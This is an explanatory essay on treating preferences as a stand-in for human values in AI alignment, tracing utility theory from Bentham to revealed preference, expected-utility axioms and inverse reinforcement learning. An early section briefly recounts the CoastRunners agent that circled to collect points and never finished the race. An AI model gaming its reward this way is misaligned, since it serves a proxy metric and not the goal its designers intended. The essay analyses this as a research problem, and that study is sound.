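# Preferences as a stand-in for human values in AI alignment: the rational-choice roots and the rational, well-informed agent

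## What does it mean to align an AI system with a person's preferences?

AI alignment is the branch of AI research that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, or in keeping with their values. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment of general-purpose AI written for policymakers, describes alignment as a system's tendency to use its abilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. Its glossary leaves open whose intentions and values those are. They may be the developer's, the user's, a community's or a whole society's.

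In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel divides the alignment problem into a technical part, which is how to encode values or principles in a machine so that it reliably acts on them, and a normative part, which is what values or principles to choose. Gabriel doubts that engineers can neatly separate the two by solving the technical part first and adding the values later, because their methods may limit the kinds of value they can encode.

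One such method is reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward that someone has to specify. Gabriel recalls an agent that researchers had trained to maximise its score in the racing game CoastRunners. It kept circling to collect points and never finished the race. This kind of failure is usually called goal misspecification, because the objective that the designers wrote down was an imperfect proxy for the one they had in mind. "Human values" is a much vaguer goal than finishing a race, and nobody can instruct a learning algorithm to increase fairness or kindness without first deciding what the algorithm should count.

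A preference is a comparative attitude in which a person ranks one option above another. People reveal these rankings in what they buy, click on or say, and a computer can store them as data. If the rankings are orderly enough, a utility function can represent them by assigning higher numbers to preferred options, and a machine can then search for the option with the highest number. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes representing values as preferences, and preferences as a quantity that a system can maximise, as the dominant approach in both the theory and the practice of AI alignment.

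In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) scored 94 papers on value alignment against a list of questions. They found that 82% of the papers used preferences as a stand-in for values, 87% relied on some form of utility maximisation, and 79% did not define or describe values at all. Their sampling method inflates these figures, because they chose papers that cite four well-known works, three of which have human feedback or human preferences in their titles. The figures are therefore better evidence about one very influential line of research than about alignment research as a whole.

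### Choosing, saying, faring well and valuing

The word "preference" is appealing partly because it covers so much. Hausman (2012), in *Preferences, Comparative Evaluations, and Reasons*, finds four meanings in everyday English. His dog prefers ground beef to dry food, meaning that the dog enjoys it more. A politician prefers one policy to another because she judges it better, regardless of what she enjoys. People who speak of "racial preferences" in hiring mean that a rule favours some applicants. A waiter who asks whether a customer would prefer the soup or the salad is only asking which one to bring.

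Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that a preference in the formal sense is just an ordering of two options, which can be read as a disposition to choose, a liking, or a judgement with everything taken into account. The mathematics doesn't settle which of these a researcher has in mind. Hausman argues for the last reading in economics and adds, in *Subjective total comparative evaluations* (2023), that preferences differ from wants in being comparative. Someone who wants both tea and coffee at the same moment may still prefer tea, which means that she ranks it above coffee.

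When building an AI system around a person's preferences, it helps to distinguish among what she chooses, what she says she prefers, what is good for her, and what she values.

Economists call a preference "revealed" when they infer it from what someone chose while other options were available. Suppose a man prefers lamb but orders fish because he wrongly thinks the kitchen has run out of lamb. We would wrongly infer from his order alone that he prefers fish, and we would need to know what he believed to correct the mistake. Hausman concludes that without information about beliefs, nobody can infer preferences from choices at all.

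A stated preference is one that a person reports when asked. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually trains chatbots on stated preferences, by asking people which of two answers is better. What people say often differs from what they do, which psychologists call the attitude-behaviour gap. In *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (2026), Li notes that this gap does not necessarily mean the statement is wrong. People's surroundings may prevent them from acting as they would like, or they may be giving up one thing they care about for another.

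Welfare, or well-being, is how well a person's life goes for her. What a person prefers can differ from what is good for her, even when no one has made a mistake. Hausman imagines a woman, Abigail, who prefers that the Republicans regain a majority in the United States Senate and is rightly convinced that the result will not affect her own interests. Her preference is about the country. Preferences and welfare can also differ because something has gone wrong. Gabriel mentions people who choose what harms them because they do not know that it will, are addicted, or discount the future too steeply.

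Values are harder to define, and accounts of them differ. Here, they mean the standards and ideals a person appeals to when explaining her preferences, such as honesty, friendship, or beauty. Many value words express what philosophers call thick concepts, which both describe and evaluate. For example, calling a remark cruel both describes and condemns it. "Preferred" is a thinner term because it means only that one option was ranked above another, without indicating why. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think the missing reasons matter in practice. Suppose a user picks one draft of a letter over another. She may have picked it for its tact or its accuracy, and a system that cannot tell which has little basis for choosing between them when the next letter requires a tradeoff.

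Many alignment methods depend on treating some of these as the same thing. Li says, roughly, that most of the AI systems now in wide use are built on the assumption that if a system behaves in line with human preferences, it will also behave in line with human values.

### The four theses of preferentism

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this way of thinking preferentism, a term borrowed from the philosophy of welfare, and define it by four theses.

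1. Human behaviour is well modelled as an approximate attempt to satisfy preferences as far as possible, and a utility or reward function can represent those preferences.
2. To be a rational agent is to maximise expected utility, and designers should build and analyse AI systems by that standard.
3. An AI system is aligned with one person when it acts so as to satisfy that person's preferences as far as possible.
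4. An AI system is aligned with many people when it does the same for their preferences added together, or combined in some other way.

The first thesis describes people. It comes from rational choice theory, which holds that people choose as if maximising the satisfaction of consistent preferences. Hausman describes several conditions for consistency. Completeness requires that, of any two options, a person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity requires that if she ranks tea above coffee and coffee above water, she ranks tea above water. Context independence requires that her ranking of two options stay the same across settings, whatever else is on offer. Hausman regards these as idealisations that no real person fully meets, though someone choosing between three cars on a shortlist may come close.

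The second thesis uses expected utility to extend the idea to choices with uncertain outcomes. An action's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome. An action with a one-in-four chance of an outcome worth 80, and otherwise an outcome worth 20, has an expected utility of 35. An agent who meets the standard chooses that gamble over a guaranteed 30. The thesis is about how a rational agent ought to choose, so it would still hold even if hardly anybody chose that way.

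The third thesis is about what the machine is for. Someone could accept the other two, that people are consistent and that rational agents maximise expected utility, and still deny that a good assistant gives its user whatever she ranks highest. Conversely, a researcher may believe firmly in satisfying people's preferences and think rational choice theory a hopeless guide to what those preferences are. If the first thesis is false, the machine will misread the person, but if the third is false, it can do the wrong thing even when it understands her preferences perfectly.

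Zhi-Xuan and colleagues present the four theses as a cluster of views rather than a single theory, and say that most approaches to alignment assume at least two. They drew up the list to argue against it, so a defender might word it more cautiously. The fourth thesis raises problems of voting, fairness and conflicting interests that would remain even if each person's preferences were in perfect order. The first three, which concern one person and one machine, are the main subject here.

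### An invented case: the care worker

Imagine a care worker in a residential home who uses an AI assistant for her rota and letters. A senior post opens at the home, and the assistant offers to help her apply. She replies that she does not want help and would rather stay in her current job.

If her preference is whatever she says it is, then the third thesis implies that the assistant should drop the subject. But she believes that the senior post pays the same as her own, when it pays a good deal more. Her answer also depends on how the assistant describes the move. She turns it down when it is described as handing over the residents she now looks after, but says she would like it when it is described as taking charge of a team. Over the years she has applied for several senior posts, and her employer has refused her every time. She minded at first, but now she says that she is content and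 that a job like that was never really for her.

Her preference is misinformed because it rests on a false belief about the pay. We could find out how much the mistake matters by telling her the salary and seeing whether she changes her mind. If she does, philosophers would say that her informed preference, the one she would have with all the relevant information and no errors of reasoning, differed from her actual one all along. Gabriel lists informed preferences among the things that AI might be aligned with. This would mean that the system does what I would want it to do if I were rational and informed.

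The change in her answer when the wording changes is a separate problem, because telling her the salary doesn't show which answer the assistant should follow. Both descriptions of the job are accurate, and she may already know every fact that either brings to mind. Her preference is context-dependent, meaning that she ranks the same two options differently in different settings. If her ranking of the two jobs had changed because the assistant mentioned a third, that would be menu dependence, a special case with its own literature.

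Some apparent reversals are sensible. Hausman gives the example of a person who prefers bread to cereal when there is butter and cereal to bread when there is none. He observes that the inconsistency disappears once we count bread with butter and bread without butter as different options. A similar redescription would help the care worker if the two wordings draw her attention to different features of the job that she cares about, but not if they merely put her in a different mood.

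After years of refusals, the care worker's preference may be adaptive, meaning that it formed or changed because the other option is, or seems, out of reach. This is easy to confuse with discouragement, in which she would still want the senior post but not apply because she expects another refusal. With an adaptive preference, her ranking has changed, and she now sincerely prefers her present job. Gabriel quotes the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen, who says that people who have known little but misfortune "may be more easily reconciled to deprivations" than others. Her preference could be adaptive even if everything she believes about her past is true, since her employer really did turn her down. To find out whether it is, one would have to ask what she would want if her applications had gone differently, which can't be learned from facts about the vacancy.

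The three conditions can overlap. If a new manager would gladly promote her, then her belief that the post is out of reach is false, and her preference is misinformed as well as adaptive. A care worker might also refuse the promotion when none of the three conditions applies. Even if she knew the salary, gave the same answer however the assistant phrased the question, and had never been turned down, she might still say no because she likes sitting with the residents and senior staff spend their days on paperwork. She might even agree that the promotion would be better for her, but stay for the residents' sake. An assistant that kept suggesting the promotion would then at best annoy her.

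She could type the same sentence in each of these versions, and a developer who collected it as training data would label it every time as a preference for the job she already has.

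## How did economists come to describe a person by a ranking of options?

Nineteenth-century economists used "utility" to mean an amount of pleasure. By the middle of the twentieth century, they used it to mean a set of numbers that represent how someone ranks her options, and these numbers need not correspond to any feeling. At each step in this change, economists dropped an assumption that they could not check by observation and had found they did not need. The first thesis of preferentism, that people behave as if maximising a utility function, uses the resulting description of a person as a ranking of options.

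### Pleasure as a quantity

The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who founded utilitarianism in the late eighteenth century, judged actions and laws by the happiness they produce. He thought pleasures could in principle be added up, according to how intense they are, how long they last and how many people feel them. In the 1870s William Stanley Jevons and a few others built an economic theory of the consumer on this idea. Hands (2007), in *Economics, Psychology, and the History of Consumer Choice Theory*, describes utility in the British version of the theory as cardinal and hedonistic. Cardinal means that the sizes of the numbers were meaningful, so if one basket of goods gave a shopper 20 units and another gave her 25, the gap of 5 was a real quantity. The theory was hedonistic because those units measured pleasant feeling. In 1881 Francis Edgeworth wished for a "hedonimeter", an instrument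 that would register pleasure as a thermometer registers heat.

The theory explained a good deal. For example, if each extra loaf gives a shopper less pleasure than the last, she will keep buying bread until her next penny would bring more pleasure spent on something else. But no instrument could measure pleasure, and the main evidence for amounts of it was introspection. Nineteenth-century economists accepted introspection as a kind of observation, and John Stuart Mill, a strict empiricist, defended it. By the early twentieth century scientific opinion had turned against it, and the Russian economist Eugene Slutsky argued in 1915 that economics would have no solid basis until it stopped depending on psychological assumptions. Mill and Slutsky both wanted a theory based on observation, as Hands points out, but they would have disagreed about what counts as observation.

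### A ranking is enough

The Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto had by then found a way to do without measurable pleasure. Hicks and Allen (1934) explain his argument simply in *A Reconsideration of the Theory of Value*. If we know how much utility a person would get from every possible basket, we can work out which of any two baskets she prefers, or whether she is indifferent between them. But we can't work out the amounts of utility from her preferences. Five baskets, in ascending order of preference, could carry the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, or 1, 4, 9, 16, 25, or 1, 2, 4, 5, 7. All three series rank the baskets the same way, so a person who always took the basket with the highest number would buy the same things whichever series we used. Hicks and Allen conclude that nothing she does could show that one series is right and the others wrong.

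Economists call this kind of utility ordinal because it carries information only about order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the modern form of the result, which is that a utility function can represent a person's ranking of a finite set of options exactly when the ranking is complete and transitive. Such a ranking has no gaps or loops, so we can line the options up from worst to best, with ties where the person is indifferent, and number them in that order.

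Once economists gave up quantities of utility, they had to rebuild parts of the theory. In the series 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 each step up adds the same amount of utility, while in 1, 4, 9, 16, 25 each step adds more than the last. Since both series describe the same person equally well, it no longer made sense to say that each extra loaf adds less utility than the one before. Hicks and Allen replaced this principle with a claim about swaps. They assumed that if someone loses a little bread and is given just enough cheese to make up for it, then loses the same amount of bread again, she will need more cheese the second time. This assumption serves most of the purposes that diminishing pleasure used to serve, and we can state it entirely in terms of how she ranks baskets of goods.

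Hicks and Allen's argument shows only that choices among baskets cannot reveal amounts of pleasure. Pleasure could still have amounts, and someone who trusts other evidence, such as people's reports of how they feel, could accept the argument and keep the older concept. Hicks and Allen thought economics was better off without it. A theory that takes a ranking as given, without explaining what lies behind it, becomes what they called a "general logic of choice", and it applies to a saint as well as to a miser.

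### Comparisons between people

The older theory had allowed economists to compare one person's utility with another's. If pleasure is a quantity, and an extra pound gives a poor woman more of it than it gives a rich man, then moving a pound from him to her raises the total. The British economist Lionel Robbins objected in the 1930s that no observation could test such a claim. An economist can find out what each person would give up for a pound, but can't use their answers to measure both people's satisfaction on one scale. Robbins concluded that anyone who makes the comparison is adding a value judgement to the economics.

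A ranking doesn't show how good or bad the options are for a person. Two people may rank the same three holidays in the same order, even if the holidays range from torment to a dream come true for one person and from very bad to bad for the other.

*What is the general Welfare?* (Manski, 2025) describes how economists judged policy once they had given up comparing one person's satisfaction with another's. In the 1930s and 1940s, the founders of the "new welfare economics" fell back on Pareto efficiency, a standard that approves a change only if it makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. Few real policies meet that standard, so Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed judging efficiency separately from who gets what, by asking whether the winners could in principle compensate the losers, even if they never do. Much cost-benefit analysis still works this way, adding up what each person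 would pay for a change. Richer people can pay more, so their wishes count for more. Manski cites two supporters of the method who admit that it would recommend moving police officers from a poor neighbourhood to a wealthy one.

### Starting from choices alone

Even a ranking is something in a person's head. In *A Note on the Pure Theory of Consumer's Behaviour* (1938), the American economist Paul Samuelson found "vestigial traces of the utility concept" in much of the most modern work of his time. His predecessors had given up utility because nobody can observe it, yet they still reasoned about the swaps that would leave a shopper exactly as well off as before, which nobody can observe directly either. He thought the explanation was circular if the only reason to believe in these swaps was that they led to plausible predictions about what people buy.

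Samuelson started instead with what people buy at known prices and incomes. If someone buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, the first is revealed preferred to the second. Under the weak axiom of revealed preference, if basket x is revealed preferred to a different basket y, then y is never revealed preferred to x.

A shopper spends £10 a day on bread and cheese. On Monday a loaf costs £1 and a cheese costs £2, and she buys 2 loaves and 4 cheeses. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and she buys 4 loaves and 2 cheeses. At Monday's prices, Tuesday's basket would have cost 4 × £1 + 2 × £2 = £8. She could have afforded it, so Monday's basket is revealed preferred to Tuesday's. At Tuesday's prices, Monday's basket would have cost 2 × £2 + 4 × £1 = £8, so Tuesday's basket is also revealed preferred to Monday's, which violates the weak axiom.

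Indifference between the two baskets can't explain her choices, because each day she could have bought the other basket and had £2 left. On Monday her £10 would have bought 4 loaves and 3 cheeses, which is Tuesday's basket plus a cheese. If she likes cheese, she ranks this larger basket above Tuesday's. She chose Monday's basket over the larger one, so Monday's basket must also rank above Tuesday's. By the same reasoning, her choice on Tuesday, when she could have bought 3 loaves and 4 cheeses, puts Tuesday's basket above Monday's. If she prefers more food to less, no ranking fits both choices, so no utility function does either.

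The weak axiom compares purchases two at a time. Houthakker, in *Revealed Preference and the Utility Function* (1950), pointed out that this is not enough to settle whether a utility function describes someone's preferences, except in the unrealistic case where there are only two goods. Suppose a woman has £3 a week to spend on one packet of something hot to drink:

| Week | Tea | Coffee | Cocoa | What she buys |
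|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £3 | £2 | £4 | Tea |
| 2 | £4 | £3 | £2 | Coffee |
| 3 | £2 | £4 | £3 | Cocoa |

Suppose a shopper buys one drink a week. In the first week she buys tea when she could have had coffee, in the second coffee when she could have had cocoa, and in the third cocoa when she could have had tea. Each week she couldn't afford the remaining drink, so no two of her choices contradict each other. But together the three choices form a loop, so no ranking of the drinks from best to worst can fit them all.

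Houthakker's strong axiom forbids loops of any length. Peters and Wakker (1996), in *Cycle-preserving extension of demand functions to new commodities*, credit him and Jean Ville with proving that a pattern of demand fits some preference ranking if and only if it obeys this axiom. In 1953, Samuelson asked whether it would be enough to rule out loops up to some fixed length. With two goods, ruling out loops of two is enough. Peters and Wakker extended an earlier result for three goods to show that with more than two goods, no fixed length is enough, because some possible pattern of demand has no loops up to that length but contains a longer one.

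The test is also all or nothing, so one careless purchase can make a shopper fail it. Varian's *Goodness-of-Fit for Revealed Preference Tests* therefore describes ways to measure how close a set of purchases comes to passing. These measures are useful, but they change the claim, because the economist now assumes that the shopper has a consistent ranking but sometimes departs from it. The economist must also decide how much departure to accept.

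Historians disagree about whether Samuelson wanted to rid economics of mental states altogether. In the usual story, which Hands retells, he did. Moscati (2019), in *Not a behaviorist*, reviewed his work from 1936 to 1940 and found that he was defending ordinal utility from about mid-1938. Wong, in *The Foundation of Paul Samuelson's Revealed Preference Theory*, disputes that Samuelson's papers on the subject are consistent with one another.

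If a preference is just a pattern of choice, choices cannot misrepresent it. Most philosophers and decision theorists now hold instead that a preference is a judgement that explains choices. On this view, choices are evidence of preference, and the evidence can mislead, as when a man who prefers lamb orders fish because he thinks the lamb has run out. Sen's objections to revealed preference depend on distinguishing these two meanings of preference. Hands, in *The Road to Rationalization*, finds the same uncertainty about what a preference is throughout the theory's history. Economists presented each new version of the theory as closer to observation than the last, but never agreed on what they were observing.

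### Putting the numbers back

Ordinal utility is of little help when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose one gamble gives equal chances of outcomes numbered 2 and 4, and another gives equal chances of outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first gamble seems better. But the numbers only record the order of the outcomes, so we could just as well number the top outcome 10 instead of 5, and then the second gamble would have the higher average. To compare gambles, we need numbers that also reflect the distances between options.

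Frank Ramsey suggested a way to put numbers on a person's preferences in 1926, and the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern developed it in 1944. Their method has the person rank lotteries as well as outcomes. Suppose a nurse ranks a job in a hospital above one in a care home, and the care home above a call centre. She is offered a choice between the care home for certain and a lottery that gives her either the hospital or the call centre. She will take the lottery if the hospital is almost sure to come up and refuse it if the call centre is. At some probability in between, she is indifferent.

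Say this happens when the lottery gives a 70% chance of the hospital. If we set the utility of the hospital at 1 and that of the call centre at 0, the lottery has an expected utility of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. Since she regards the care home as equally good, its utility is also 0.7. The numbers we choose for the endpoints are arbitrary, just as water freezes at 0 degrees on the Celsius scale and 32 on the Fahrenheit scale. If we had set the call centre at 1 and the hospital at 5, the care home would have a utility of 3.8, which is still 70% of the way from the call centre to the hospital.

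This procedure takes for granted that the nurse ranks lotteries by their expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that we need not assume it outright, because it follows from four axioms about her preferences:

- Completeness: her ranking of the lotteries has no gaps.
- Transitivity: her ranking has no loops.
- Continuity: if B comes between A and C in her ranking, there is some lottery between A and C that she regards as exactly as good as B.
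- Independence: if she ranks B at least as high as A, she still does so after we mix each of them with the same chance of some other outcome C.

They proved that her preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if we can assign each outcome a number, its utility, so that she always ranks lotteries by expected utility. Once we pick a zero and a unit, only one such assignment fits.

Continuity can look too strong, because many people say they would not accept any chance of death, however small, for $10. Yet the same people would cross a road to pick up a $10 note, despite the small chance that a car will kill them.

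The nurse's 0.7 reflects only which risks she would take, not how happy the care home would make her compared with the hospital. A colleague who would enjoy each of the three jobs exactly as much as she would, but who hates risking her livelihood, might refuse to give up the care home for less than a 90% chance of the hospital, which would make the colleague's number 0.9. The number does not measure welfare either. The nurse may rank the care home where she does because the residents need her, or because she wrongly believes that the hospital has no night shifts, and the same procedure would produce a number in either case.

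### Adding beliefs and fixing tastes

Outside a casino, people seldom know the exact chances. Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) set out a theory that does not need them, in which people rank acts whose outcomes depend on the state of the world. For example, a walk without an umbrella is very comfortable if the day stays dry and miserable if it rains, while a walk with one is comfortable either way. Savage proved that if someone's ranking of acts obeys his axioms, we can derive from it both a utility function for the outcomes and a single set of probabilities that represents her beliefs. The basic idea is that we can infer her beliefs from her bets. If she can win the same prize by betting on heads or on tails, and strictly prefers heads, she presumably thinks heads more likely.

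In theory, Savage's method solves the problem of working out what people want without first knowing what they believe. But it requires a person to rank a huge number of acts, including some that make no sense. Suppose someone enjoys lemonade more on hot days. The theory works only if we describe the outcome fully, as "drinking lemonade in hot weather". Yet she must also rank every possible pairing of states with outcomes, including one that pairs cold weather with drinking lemonade in hot weather. Richard Jeffrey's later theory leaves out such impossible acts, but the same preferences can then fit two sets of probabilities that differ on which of two events is more likely. If we consider only options that a person could really face, her preferences may not determine what she believes.

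An economist who combines choices made at different times also has to assume that the person's tastes didn't change between them. The shopper who bought mostly cheese on Monday and mostly bread on Tuesday violated the weak axiom only if one ranking is supposed to cover both days. If her tastes changed overnight, both purchases may be sensible. But an economist who can always appeal to a change of taste can explain away any evidence.

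In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977), Gary Becker and George Stigler proposed that economists treat tastes as stable over time and similar from person to person, and look to prices, incomes and what people have learned to explain differences in behaviour. On their account, someone who comes to love classical music by listening to it has the same tastes as before, but has become better at listening, so an hour of music now gives her more. They defended the assumption by the explanations it leads to. That is a fair way to defend a rule of method, but the assumption is much less convincing as a description of people. A care worker who minded being refused promotion, and now says that a senior post was never for her, may really have come to want something different, and an economist can't rule this out by assuming that tastes are stable.

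### Does a rational person have to obey the axioms?

Classical economists often used expected utility theory to describe how people choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* treats it as a theory of how people should choose, as does the second thesis of preferentism. Those who defend the theory in this form need a reason to think that people who depart from it are making a mistake.

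The best-known argument for transitivity is the money pump, which goes back at least to the 1950s. Suppose the woman who ranks tea above coffee, coffee above cocoa and cocoa above tea has a packet of coffee. A trader offers her tea for her coffee and a penny, and she accepts because she prefers tea. He then offers her cocoa for the tea and a penny, and finally coffee for the cocoa and a penny, and she accepts both offers for the same reason. She ends up with the coffee she started with and is three pence poorer, although each trade was an improvement by her own ranking. The trader can repeat the cycle until her money runs out.

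The argument assumes that she considers each trade separately. If she foresaw the whole series, she could refuse to start, and philosophers are still revising the argument. Larry Temkin has questioned transitivity itself. Someone might compare two cars mainly for speed, the second and a third mainly for safety, and the first and third mainly for looks. Temkin sees no reason why three comparisons made on different grounds should produce a consistent ranking. John Broome replies that if the comparison changes something that matters about a car, we should describe it as a different option, and if it doesn't, the car is as desirable as before. This preserves transitivity, but we need some limit on what counts as a different option, because nobody could violate the axiom if every change of setting created a new one.

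Completeness is harder to defend. One example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is whether a person should be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people living to the age of sixty. This is no problem for an economist who equates preferences with choices, since the person will have to choose something. But if a preference is a judgement, she may not have made one, which is different from being indifferent. Someone indifferent between careers in nursing and music should choose nursing if its salary rises by £100 a year, but many people would remain just as undecided.

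A trader could try to exploit her by getting her to swap nursing with the extra £100 for music, and then music for nursing without the extra £100, since she has no preference between the options in either swap. She would end up £100 a year worse off. But unlike the tea drinker, she does not prefer either swap to keeping what she has, so she can avoid the loss by refusing any option worse than one she has already given up. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues agree that rational agents need not comply with expected utility theory. Instead of completeness, Jeffrey required only that a person could fill in the gaps in her preferences without breaking the other axioms. That seems more reasonable, but there are usually many ways to fill in the gaps, and each can give a different utility function.

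The standard case against independence comes from the French economist Maurice Allais, who published it in 1953. In one version, a person draws one of a hundred numbered tickets, and chooses first between lotteries 1 and 2 and then between lotteries 3 and 4:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| Lottery 2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
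| Lottery 3 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| Lottery 4 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people strictly prefer lottery 2 to lottery 1, and lottery 3 to lottery 4. They take the certain $2,400 when they can get it, but when they will probably win nothing anyway, they accept slightly worse odds for a bigger prize. No utility function allows this combination. Write u for the utility of each prize. Preferring lottery 2 to lottery 1 means that

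u($2,400) > 0.01 u($0) + 0.33 u($2,500) + 0.66 u($2,400).

Subtracting 0.66 u($2,400) from both sides leaves

0.34 u($2,400) > 0.01 u($0) + 0.33 u($2,500).

Preferring lottery 3 to lottery 4 means that

0.33 u($2,500) + 0.67 u($0) > 0.34 u($2,400) + 0.66 u($0).

Subtracting 0.66 u($0) from both sides gives the opposite inequality. The contradiction comes from the last column, tickets 35 to 100, where the two lotteries in each pair pay the same. Independence requires people to ignore those tickets, but they do not.

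Savage first made the Allais choices, as most people do, then decided that he had made a mistake and changed his answer. Others think that the choices are reasonable and the axiom is wrong. One can also defend both the choices and the axiom by saying that winning nothing is worse for someone who has just turned down a certain $2,400. The $0 in lottery 1 is then a different outcome from the $0 in lottery 3, so the choices no longer contradict the axiom. But Savage's theory would then require a person to rank acts in which she wins nothing after turning down a certain prize that nobody offered her. The Allais choices are strong evidence that expected utility theory misdescribes many people. Whether those people are irrational depends on whether it is a mistake to care about certainty for its own sake, as anyone who treats the axiom as a requirement of rationality must assume.

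### From "can be represented" to "is good for her"

If all these objections fail and a person's preferences satisfy every axiom, we can represent her as maximising expected utility, but this doesn't imply that she is better off when she gets what she ranks higher.

Economists have often wanted to infer from people's choices whether they are better off. According to Econlib's *Paul Anthony Samuelson*, Samuelson's goal in introducing revealed preference was to tell from a consumer's choices whether a change in prices had left her better or worse off. If she buys a new basket when she could still afford the old one, we can conclude that she has gained only if we assume that what she ranks higher is better for her. None of the axioms concerns what is good for anyone, so they don't supply that assumption. Manski stresses that the economic concept of utility places no restrictions on what people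 seek to maximise. Someone who cares most about justice for others and someone who wants the state to discriminate against people she dislikes can both have consistent preferences.

A person's preferences can satisfy the four axioms and still be bad for her. Suppose one woman ranks every lottery by how good it would be for her, and her preferences satisfy the axioms. The same things are good and bad for a second woman, but she has the reverse ranking, so she always chooses whatever is worst for her. Her preferences satisfy the axioms too, and her utility function is the first woman's with a minus sign in front. Because her preferences have no gaps or loops, the tea trader could not make any money from her.

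Nobody is much like the second woman, and most people probably do know something about their own interests. But that is a claim about people, and it needs its own evidence. The economist John Harsanyi counted only people's "true" preferences, which are roughly their informed ones, rather than the preferences they actually have.

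## How did this model of the person get into AI?

Economists developed the utility function to describe consumers. AI researchers first used it to design machines, and later to describe the people those machines were supposed to serve.

Many of these researchers learned AI from *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a textbook that Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig first published in 1995. The book organises the field around the rational agent, a system that does whatever it can expect to score best on some performance measure, given what it has observed and already knows. When outcomes are uncertain, Russell and Norvig take this to mean maximising expected utility, which they justify with von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. Economists were still disputing whether those axioms described people when the textbook used them to specify how software should act.

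Someone has to supply the performance measure, and the CoastRunners agent showed how easy it is to supply a bad one. Many jobs have no obvious measure, and in 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues gave the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. If nobody can write down the reward, perhaps a machine could work it out by watching people who do the job well.

### Working backwards from behaviour

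In 1964, the engineer Rudolf Kalman solved a version of this problem that didn't involve people. Control engineers normally start from a quantity they want to minimise, such as fuel burnt or distance off course, and look for the steering rule that does so. Kalman started from the steering rule and asked which quantities it would minimise. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace the field of inverse optimal control to this work.

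Economists came to a similar problem separately. In 1987 John Rust, who co-wrote that survey, studied the man who maintained the city buses in Madison, Wisconsin, and decided when to replace their engines. Rust looked for the costs that would make the man's decisions the best ones available. Economists call such work structural because its aim is to recover the preferences and beliefs behind people's behaviour. This lets them predict the effects of policies that nobody has tried. Denmark, for example, has taxed new cars so heavily for so long that its records contain little evidence of what a lower tax would do. As Rawat and Rust recount, Gillingham and colleagues estimated Danish car owners' preferences and then simulated other tax rates. They concluded that a lower tax on new cars and a higher tax on petrol would leave most Danes better off, in the sense that they would get more of what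 they prefer according to the model.

Russell (1998) posed the problem for machine learning in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. Two years later he and Andrew Ng published *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, which gave the first methods for solving it. They describe a person's circumstances as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions open to her in each, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, a reward for each step, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 10 two steps away is worth 8.1 now. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a known reward and searches for the best behaviour, whereas inverse reinforcement learning starts with known behaviour and searches for a reward that would make that behaviour best.

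A reward inferred from what people do can carry over to situations that nobody has demonstrated, where copying is little help. For some tasks this works very well. Brian Ziebart and colleagues fitted a reward to the routes of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh and correctly predicted nearly 80% of the journeys they had not used for fitting. Google Maps researchers later fitted a reward with 360 million adjustable numbers to 110 million trips, and Rawat and Rust report that the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

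### Too many rewards fit

Ng and Russell also found that a large set of rewards fits any given behaviour, a serious difficulty they called degeneracy. The simplest such reward is zero for everything. If nothing matters to a person, all her options are equally good, so anything she does is consistent with that reward. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, note that the problem remains even with perfect information about the best behaviour, as Russell had observed in 1998.

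Suppose a person faces ten situations with two possible actions in each. We can summarise her behaviour in ten numbers, one for how often she takes the first action in each situation. But specifying a reward for every action in every situation takes twenty numbers, and the ten that summarise her behaviour aren't enough to determine them.

Suppose a woman turns left at a crossroads every morning and walks to a bakery. A reward for reaching the bakery and a reward for turning left would both fit her behaviour perfectly. If the bakery then moves to the road on the right, the first reward predicts that she will turn right, while the second predicts that she will keep turning left. A robot that ran her errands using the second reward would miss the bakery. Rawat and Rust show that we can always construct an explanation of the second kind by setting the reward for each action to the logarithm of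 how often the person takes it. This reward fits the behaviour perfectly but doesn't explain why the person acts that way.

Choosing the wrong reward has practical effects. Fu and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot with a method that ties the learned reward to the training conditions, then disabled two of its legs. The robot failed completely. When they used a method designed to separate the reward from those conditions, the robot developed a new crawling gait.

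Ng and Russell addressed this by picking the reward under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This selects a single reward, but a wide margin is not evidence that the person has it. Economists usually fix the reward of one action in each situation in advance. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) gives the example of assigning zero to an outside option, such as not buying. If that assumption is wrong, the model will still fit the data perfectly, but its rewards will be wrong and its predictions may fail under new conditions.

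Watching the same person in different surroundings gives better evidence. Cao and colleagues proved, for a model in which choices are partly random, that observing someone in two sufficiently different environments can determine the reward, except for a constant added to all its values. In the example, we would move the bakery and see where the woman goes.

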